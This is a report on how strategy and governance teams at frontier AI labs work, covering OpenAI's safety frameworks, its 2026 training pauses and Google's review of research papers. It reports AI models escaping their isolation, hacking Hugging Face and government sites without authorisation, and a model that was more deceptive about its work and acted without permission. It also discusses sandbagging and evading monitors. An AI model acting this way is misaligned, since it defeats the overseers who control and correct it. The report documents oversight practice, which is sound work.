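# Strategy and governance teams inside AI labs and the limits on publishing their research

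## Who does strategy and governance work inside an AI lab

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ staff mainly to forecast how quickly AI will improve, decide what would make a model too dangerous to release, and work out what the company should want from governments. These staff publish some of their work, but regulators and everyone else outside the company can't read the rest. This matters more because outsiders often can't redo the work themselves. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes that its own research institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess".

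A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Strategy staff analyse what a lab, a government or the world should do about advanced AI, and in what order. Governance staff design and apply the rules a lab uses to judge risk and decide on training, use and release. Outsiders easily confuse both groups with technical safety researchers, who run experiments on the models themselves, and with global affairs, the part of a company that handles lobbying, government relations and public positions.

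### One question on four desks

The differences are easier to see with a single question: how fast is AI speeding up AI research? Suppose that engineers at a lab notice that projects which took ten weeks a year ago now take five, and suspect that the lab's own models are the reason. (The numbers are invented.)

Technical safety researchers would test the suspicion. They might give the model to some engineers but not others, set both groups matched tasks, and compare how long they take. They might also let the model do the research alone and watch whether it hides its mistakes or evades the software that monitors it.

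Governance staff would compare that measurement with a rule such as the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document from May 2026 explaining how the company meets Californian and European law. The framework sorts the danger of humans losing control of a model into three tiers. A Tier 1 model reliably finishes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of expert humans. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself, as they do here. Someone then has to decide which tier the model is in, usually on incomplete evidence.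 OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it.

Strategy staff start from the measurement and ask how long the next halving will take if the speed-up reinforces itself, and whether rival labs are seeing the same thing. They also ask whether the lab should slow down or warn a government, and if so, which government and whether to do so before or after telling the public. Anthropic has published some measurements of its own speed-up, and its institute's agenda includes similar questions about "who in the world should be made aware" if AI systems begin to improve their own successors round after round (recursive self-improvement), and how anyone should govern such systems.

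Global affairs has to settle what the company will say. If a legislator proposes that labs report such speed-ups, the company needs a position on the bill and an answer for journalists who ask about it. Here the interests of the four desks start to diverge. If the strategy staff write a memo concluding that governments have about a year to prepare, that is a result for them, but it may be a problem for the lobbyist with a hearing next week.

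In practice, one person may do two of these jobs, and a company may put two of the groups under one manager, as Google has done.

### Where the teams came from

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, opened a research unit for ethics and society in 2017. OpenAI was doing policy research by 2018, when its staff and academics from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere wrote a widely read report on malicious uses of AI. That year OpenAI also published a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Former OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, who had run policy there, founded Anthropic in 2021.

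These early groups mostly wrote for outside readers. Staff with a formal role in decisions about models came later. At OpenAI, the change dates from 18 December 2023, when the company issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework. According to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, the framework formed a dedicated Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, and limited deployment or development according to risk. From then on, some OpenAI staff were writing assessments that could, at least in principle, delay a product. A company has more reason to be careful with such assessments than with an essay on AI and society.

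### The teams in late 2026

Anthropic has the most visible arrangement. It launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the Institute's size at about 30 people and called it an internal think tank. Clark leads it as Head of Public Benefit. The Institute absorbed three existing research teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find their limits; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic also announced new work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

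The first hires suggest that the company wants the Institute to cover a wide range of subjects. Matt Botvinick, who was a senior research director at Google DeepMind before he went to Yale Law School, leads the work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI to connect the economics work to model training. By the definitions above, the Institute's red team does technical experiments and its forecasters do strategy work.

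Anthropic has a separate Public Policy team, under its former Head of External Affairs, Sarah Heck, to lobby on subjects where the company has already "defined priorities and perspectives". These include export controls and, it seems, protecting electricity customers from the cost of data centres (the company's phrase is "energy ratepayer protections"). The Institute's job is to report what Anthropic learns, while the Public Policy team argues for what the company wants. This division is sensible, but it is still within one company and under one of its co-founders. In the announcement, Anthropic gives the Institute no part in deciding whether to release a model, and promises only that the Institute's findings will inform how the company "chooses to act".

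OpenAI spreads comparable work over several places, but its decision-making process is the clearest of the three companies'. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the decision. Under the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records why and under what foreseeable conditions the reasoning would stop holding, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations and on outside experts where it has them. These are large risks, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

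The rules are changing quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described its original framework, which dates largely from December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI's governance staff have therefore had to replace rules while models were already advancing beyond them.

OpenAI's Economic Research team is closer to a university department. OpenAI (2026) says the team studies how AI affects workers, firms, institutions and the broader economy, using product and usage data, partnerships and work with outside researchers. Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor who coordinated semiconductor policy in the Biden White House, is the company's first Chief Economist, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*. The team's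 page lists three part-time economists in residence, from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, who lead their own work, and other academics whose independent projects OpenAI supports. The page does not name the person the team reports to. General strategy work like that of Anthropic's forecasters is harder to find at OpenAI, which closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024.

Google's arrangement changed over the summer of 2026. In March, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King, reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most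 intellectual work about as well as people. An undated Stanford University biography, *Tom Lue*, gives Lue's title as VP of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind and places the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams under him. Some of DeepMind's governance staff therefore already shared a boss with its policy staff while they were still inside the lab.

In August, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and give up daily operations. Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the lab and report to Pichai. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the two councils in his message.

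### Google moves its responsibility team

Later that month Google also told staff that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, to the company's global affairs organisation. The move was part of a wider reorganisation that DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated to early September. Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) noted that the news came from the Wall Street Journal, whose reporter Erin Woo had reviewed the internal email. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays the newspaper's account in more detail. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

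Some of the team objected because they feared that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make threats harder to detect. They also expected to see less of the work on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and thought this would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google publicly denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that many of its teams work on safety and that "by bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" it was strengthening their influence on models and products.

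That answer addresses the distance between responsibility teams, but the staff were worried about the distance to the people building Gemini. Google had made a similar argument in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If closeness helped in 2024, it is hard to see why distance would do no harm in 2026. But Google had also put other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group around the same time, so centralising this sort of work was not new, and a central team can serve products that DeepMind doesn't run.

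Access and independence are separate problems, though the staff raised them together. Access is a practical problem. A team that checks whether a model could help someone make a pathogen needs the model before release, preferably without its safeguards, and needs to hear about new abilities early enough to test them. People who work near the developers learn much of this in conversation, while people in another division have to file requests and can only ask for things they know exist.

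Independence depends on who sets the team's budget, who promotes its members, and who can withhold its results. By that measure global affairs is an awkward place for the team, since its managers are responsible for the company's standing with governments, and a finding that a Google model gives real help with a weapon damages that standing. But DeepMind had a conflict of interest too. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development and the Gemini app, so a risk team under him would work for the executive whose launches it might delay. DeepMind has also been losing its own independence for years. Time has reported that its leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy from Google in 2021, and that Google merged it with another AI team, Google Brain, in 2023. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that losing its own chief executive meant the parent company was absorbing the lab somewhat further;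 one called it a "small step". On balance, the fear about access looks better founded than the fear about independence, because the team has certainly moved further from the models, while both its old and new bosses have a stake in what it finds.

There is some evidence that reporting to the board makes a difference. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that scrutinises OpenAI's nonprofit, cites testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models, and had on many other occasions asked for information or more data before a final review. The group calls this limited evidence. Still, the committee sits above the executives, and no one has shown that a safety team reporting to a product chief or a head of lobbying has made similar requests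 for delays.

It is not known whether Google's team has lost access. The staff spoke before the move and were describing what they expected. A better test would be whether the team still receives Gemini models early enough to change a launch, and whether it still publishes its studies of chatbots and mental health when the results are unflattering.

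## What these teams produce and which decisions it feeds

A safety team can change a launch only if its work reaches the people who decide early enough. Much of that work begins before there is a model to test. Staff forecast what the next models will be able to do, work out how those abilities could cause harm, and set thresholds. Once a model exists, they compare its test results with the thresholds and advise on whether to keep training it, let employees use it, or release it. They also plan for incidents and help form the company's positions on laws and other labs.

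OpenAI has the clearest written procedures for this, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 it had to apply them under public scrutiny. The procedures set out who should decide what, but there is much less evidence about the daily work. Much of what OpenAI's staff said about that work in 2026 came from a press briefing, a conference talk and interviews about decisions the company had already made, where people rarely mention arguments they lost.

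### Forecasts, threat models and thresholds

A lab needs forecasts because some safeguards take months to build. Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) that, in December 2025, OpenAI was working on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and planned a council of experienced cyber defenders to work with its teams. Such forecasts matter most to the engineers and managers who have to start on the safeguards before anyone has tested the model.

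Labs usually publish their conclusions without the estimates behind them. In a statement of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to do most security work "soon", but gave no date or probability. It also wrote that signals from upcoming models showed the need for a broader approach to safety, but it did not describe those signals beyond its concerns about one model. Outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters meant three months or two years, or whether they agreed with each other.

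The next product is a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about: who would attempt it, what stops them now, and which obstacle an AI model would remove. Staff who design tests need it first so that they know what to test for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes an example for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle of three tiers if it meaningfully helps someone with only a basic technical background to create a known threat. OpenAI compares this with what the same person could have done using the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, the baseline would rise every year as ordinary search engines and chatbots improved, and a new model might never seem to add much.

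OpenAI says it can't do the full analysis for nuclear weapons because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the framework doesn't include those estimates or any scenarios that staff considered and set aside. For the purposes of European law, the whole document is a public summary of a separate safety and security framework.

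OpenAI identified some dangers without setting thresholds for them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published with the April 2025 version of the framework, listed "research categories" for which the company was still working out threat models. They included sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests, and the undermining of safeguards. A year later, most of the tiers for loss of control were still exploratory. The failure that stopped training in the summer of 2026, when models got around the controls isolating them, was closer to these categories than to the better-developed ones for weapons. OpenAI's staff had put the danger on the list, but the company had not yet tied it to a firm rule.

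Thresholds commit a developer to act on its staff's analysis. Under the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company commits not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The level that staff assign therefore determines whether their advice affects only a product launch or training as well. Other developers have made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements that such policies share, along with rules on oversight and when to test.

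Amending a framework is also governance work, though at OpenAI the lawyers run the process. The heads of safety systems and preparedness, the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, the security and compliance chiefs, and other executives may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Important changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for EU compliance. The company must then publish each important change, with its justification, within 30 days, but it has made no such promise about proposals that fail.

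### From test results to advice

OpenAI's description of how it compares a model with a threshold leaves a lot to judgement. The tests it runs before release measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, so a good score doesn't prove that the model has the ability, though a poor one can help to rule it out. Staff therefore turn to slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw the ability out, or expensive tests by outsiders. They also treat a single result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later get more out of it with better tools. OpenAI calls the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment".

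When OpenAI launches a model, it publishes details of the assessment, usually in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Readers can learn from it what the tests found and what the company concluded. Competent people could disagree about the same evidence, but OpenAI has not promised to record in the card whether a member of the advisory group thought the conclusion was wrong, or how close the decision was.

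The assessment goes to the people who decide whether training continues, whether employees may use the model in their ordinary work, and whether customers get it. The rules for release are the most developed. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases". Internal use has its own dangers, because the model can reach OpenAI's source code, staff messages and infrastructure, according to an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI describes the move from isolated research to internal use as a large change in risk.

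By August 2026, staff preparing a release also had to plan for a possible federal review. The Trump administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed selected companies on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see the models.

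OpenAI promises to publish a system card describing a model's risks when it launches the model. If safety staff persuade the company to hold a model back, that promise doesn't apply. The decisions they influenced most can therefore be the hardest to study.

### Incident plans and policy positions

Staff also write plans for when something goes wrong. OpenAI describes its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its framework but does not reproduce it there. The company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, a worried employee, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how serious it is, alert the right teams and look for the cause. They also have to work out whether the law requires the company to report it and, if not, whether to disclose it voluntarily.

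日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's rules let any employee propose an incident for publication, and that the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree about whether to publish. This helps protect against managers who would prefer silence. But the advisory group also recommends what safeguards a model needs, so in a disputed case it may be deciding whether the public hears about the failure of safeguards it recommended.

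Labs also use findings about models in their lobbying. OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda on 3 June, covering frontier safety, young users, education, jobs, deepfakes and energy. On 9 September, after a summer of incidents, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, made a more urgent appeal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national safety rules and for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". He based the case on the abilities of OpenAI's new model, Astra, on early evidence that AI was speeding up research, and on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

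Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills, and acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to back some of them but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. One of the four, SB 813, would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would rather have the federal government require such assessments, but that California's version would help in the meantime. He didn't say which bills OpenAI had reconsidered or what its earlier objections were, and any internal memo that changed the company's position is not public.

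### The August pause

Most of these tasks played a part in OpenAI's decisions between July and November 2026. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In the policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to test them fully, and that no one had told them to target Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

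OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the runs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On 7 August it separately concluded that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because of that possibility, OpenAI immediately required more monitoring whenever anyone there ran Astra with tools.

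On 18 August, OpenAI publicly explained that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company also said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* and was moving safety and alignment work (getting models to behave as their developers intend) to its newly secured research systems first. It said the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

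In its written statement, OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident and the finding on Astra as the two developments behind its sense of urgency. In the press briefing, however, it said that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". These can both be true if the company was already planning stricter controls and the incident made it move faster, but outsiders have no internal timetable to check this against.

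Astra's status was also less settled than some coverage suggested. Forlini reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that point. But OpenAI's statement that day said that Astra "may" meet the threshold. The framework's summary of the Critical level requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so training can continue if the safeguards are already good enough. Deciding whether they are good enough again takes judgement, and here OpenAI was judging its own training.

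In its August statement, OpenAI explained little about how it reached the decision. It did not give the dates of the two-week pause. It also did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, so a reader can't tell whether the pause began as a recommendation from the governance staff, an order from executives or a request from the board. The only condition OpenAI gave for starting the largest run was more evidence of alignment, and outsiders could not check whether it had met that condition.

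OpenAI later gave more detail about the incident in a report published on 26 August, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, issued their own reports. According to 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's report, the main model involved was an internal research model that the company had no plans to release. A safety framework built around product launches would have placed few requirements on that model before it did the damage.

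On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this threshold as the ability, given the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and customers were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The Critical designation, the highest level in the framework, led to stricter conditions and some delay, but OpenAI still released the model within days of the formal finding.

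### A second pause and a cancelled model

The next incident came on 20 September, when a research model working on a training task got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff did not stop the task for another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If that rule applied here, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. They may have classed the alert as less serious, or thought at first that they had an innocent explanation.

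OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This pause was broader than the one in August, which had covered one kind of training on certain models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported at the time the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also noted that the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

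During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue a task without asking the user's permission. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models instead.

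This is the best public evidence that internal assessments at OpenAI can stop a product. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks on its own, so the company had a commercial reason to release it. Its problems also fell outside the weapons and cyber thresholds. Outsiders know where the model fell short because Jain chose to explain it in an interview. Knowing how many people argued for releasing it with extra safeguards, and who made the final decision, would show much more about the standing of the safety staff.

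On the same day, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers, including its own staff, should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

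A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue a project. They must show why continuing is acceptably safe, and missing evidence counts against them. Under a threshold, staff who want to slow the project generally need evidence that the model may have become dangerous. OpenAI had already partly shifted the burden when it treated models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were.

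OpenAI also wants to use safety cases during training, which is earlier than the usual definition suggests. Feakins and colleagues define them in terms of deployment, when the system is finished and its use is known. A model in training keeps changing, so an argument that was sound at the start of a run may fail halfway through. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new complexities appear at each level of capability. How well they work will depend largely on who inside the company can reject a weak safety case and whether anyone outside gets to read it.

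### The November account

OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules took longer than the pauses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the plan on 18 August. OpenAI set no deadline, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework to turn its new practices into rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI says it now puts so much effort into the research stage because it doesn't think alignment is yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself, and because researchers sometimes run models on a scale that customers don't.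 For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics.

This filled a gap in the older rules, which had focused on release. Readers now know that there should be a review before employees get a model, and which bodies oversee the process. Under the rules, the advisory group "may" examine decisions, which could mean every decision or very few. The stage-by-stage description in 日本時事新聞 also omits the options OpenAI rejected and how it weighed the drawbacks of stopping against the risk of continuing. It doesn't mention disagreement among the staff either, although the rule on disputed disclosures suggests that the company expects some.

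An account of current practice is also easier to change than a framework. OpenAI has promised to publish and justify important changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days, but that promise doesn't cover a separate account like this one. If the company quietly dropped one of the reviews next year, outsiders might not find out until something went wrong.

### Pausing while rivals continue

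A company that pauses alone has to consider what its competitors will do in the meantime, and outsiders see this part of strategy work least. On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI wanted to develop standards with other labs and that "everything should be on the table". A careful reader might have guessed that this included a joint pause, but confirmation came only through a leak or an employee who talked. On 11 September Siddiqui, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival labs.

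Anthropic's behaviour that summer shows why the timing of such disclosures matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in mid-August Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It had resumed most of the work by the time Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

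If Anthropic's pause began soon after the incidents, then for part of it the company was publicly arguing that it didn't need one. The pause and the argument could be consistent if they concerned different models, or if the company saw a partial pause as one of its safeguards. But during those same weeks, OpenAI's staff were deciding how long to hold back their own training. Unless they had private information, they would have had to assume that their closest rival hadn't slowed down.

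Both companies signed a public letter calling for the "pacing" of frontier AI, and OpenAI has since moved towards a more definite proposal. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed joint action by labs, with government incentives and monitoring, but left the details for later. A December post by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company went further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, they proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI's pause had hurt its competitive position. They did not settle where the first limit should be or what a lab would have to do to pass it.

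## How internal analysis is approved, delayed or dropped

Altman's remarks about a joint pause became public because someone at the meeting disclosed them. An employee who wants to publish openly has to go through publication review, the internal approval required before a paper, post or report can leave the company. Work on an analysis can stop long before anyone drafts it, and an analysis can also pass review in a form its authors dislike. Complaints about secrecy at the labs are usually about the review, because that is where someone rejects a finished draft.

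### From an idea to a published paper

Suppose a strategy researcher at a lab wants to estimate how long governments have to prepare before AI systems do most of the research on their own successors. Her manager first has to let her spend time on it. The manager is unlikely to forbid the topic, but may have more urgent requests from people preparing a product launch. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who works on alignment said in an online discussion in 2025 that they had never met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to risks to human survival, but that colleagues had little incentive to start such work. The employee said that anyone who did could expect fewer promotions and less respect.

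Managers can also end a line of research by moving the people who do it. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its original paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, some to other scientific projects and some to Gemini. A reassignment like this can reduce what a lab publishes on a subject without anyone rejecting a paper.

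If the researcher gets the time, she also needs data. She would want to know how much faster the lab's engineers now work, how well its unreleased models do research, and how much computing power the next training run will use. The teams that hold these figures may refuse to share them, or take so long that she gives up. Google's responsibility staff worried about this sort of access when they objected to leaving DeepMind. If the teams refuse, she can still write a paper from public sources, but an outsider could have written it too, and readers won't know that better figures existed.

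She then has to make her analysis fit to publish. An internal memo can use shorthand, quote confidential numbers and leave a side issue half-finished, but a public paper needs sources, checking and answers to obvious objections. That may take weeks she could have spent on the next memo. A lead researcher at Anthropic said in 2025 that teams there weigh how useful a publication would be against the effort it takes. The OpenAI employee thought the company valued getting work into its products much more than writing papers. Lack of time is an innocent reason not to publish, and it probably explains a lot of unpublished research. But managers decide what staff have time for, and a company that badly wanted a paper out would usually find someone to write it.

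Reviewers see a draft only at this point. They may check it for trade secrets, legal trouble, factual mistakes or anything that could embarrass the company, and then approve it, ask for changes or refuse. Their incentives favor caution, because a lawyer who approves a damaging paper may have to answer for it, but few people will blame a lawyer for delaying a useful one by a month.

The company may also impose an embargo, a fixed delay between when research is finished and when it may be released. The effect depends on the subject. A six-month delay does little harm to a history of arms control, but if a researcher has concluded that governments have a year to prepare, the same delay uses up half of that time.

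Reviewers may approve a shorter or milder version of an analysis. This can be a reasonable compromise, especially if they remove only a few confidential figures. But the company gets credit for publishing, and readers can't see what it removed unless someone shows them the original draft.

Outsiders are much more likely to learn about some of these obstacles than others. When reviewers block a finished paper, there is a draft, a record of emails and a group of frustrated co-authors, any of whom may contact a journalist. If a manager turns down an idea in casual conversation, there is nothing to leak, and the researcher may never think of it as suppression. Refused requests for data and abandoned write-ups are almost as hard for outsiders to detect. Almost all the well-documented cases therefore concern finished drafts, though most work may stop at other stages. A lab could approve every paper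 its staff submitted and still publish nothing on an awkward question because nobody there had the job of studying it.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Outsiders know most about Google's review process, largely because reporters heard from its researchers and saw their emails in the winter of 2020–21. In December 2020 the Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its standard check of papers for problems such as disclosing trade secrets. Three employees said the policy had begun that June.

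Under the policy, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, including face analysis, the detection of people's feelings, and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. Internal web pages listed dozens more, including the oil industry, China, Israel, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. According to one page, even "seemingly inoffensive projects" could now raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

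The consultation took place before research began as well as before publication, so it could discourage a project that nobody outside would ever hear about. The three cases Reuters found all arose after researchers had written papers.

One paper dealt with the recommendation systems that services such as YouTube use to choose what people see. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. In their draft they had raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, but in the published version they wrote that it could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

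In another paper, on understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a passage about Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source. In the remaining case, which took much longer, researchers had found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a discussion of how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

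Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote that paper, later described the edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues. In his account, reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021), Google's lawyers made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers also had them delete references to Google technology, the finding about copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone, and said they had edited the paper thoroughly because they found some legal terms used inaccurately.

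Google's explanation is plausible for "breach", which has a legal meaning when personal data leaks, but much less convincing for "concerns", a word scientists use all the time. Reviewers changed how alarming the results sounded and how easily readers could connect them with Google, but the authors still published their main finding, and Google said it had no objection to the topic.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

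In the best-known case, Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company after a dispute over a paper. The paper was about the risks of large language models, a technology important to Google's business, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Gebru hoped to present it at a computer science conference. According to Vice, she submitted it for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day.

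Gebru said a manager told her weeks later that product leaders and others in the company found the paper unacceptable, and gave her about a week to act. Her own manager received a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to her but not send it. In an email quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, she complained about receiving feedback on a research paper through a confidential document to the human resources department. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out, but Google said it had accepted her resignation.

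Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave a different explanation in an email to which Google referred Fortune (2020). He said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and "ignored too much relevant research" on the problems it raised. He also complained that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. A group of Google employees who had organised a walkout in 2018 cited data from internal reviews to dispute how the company applied that rule.

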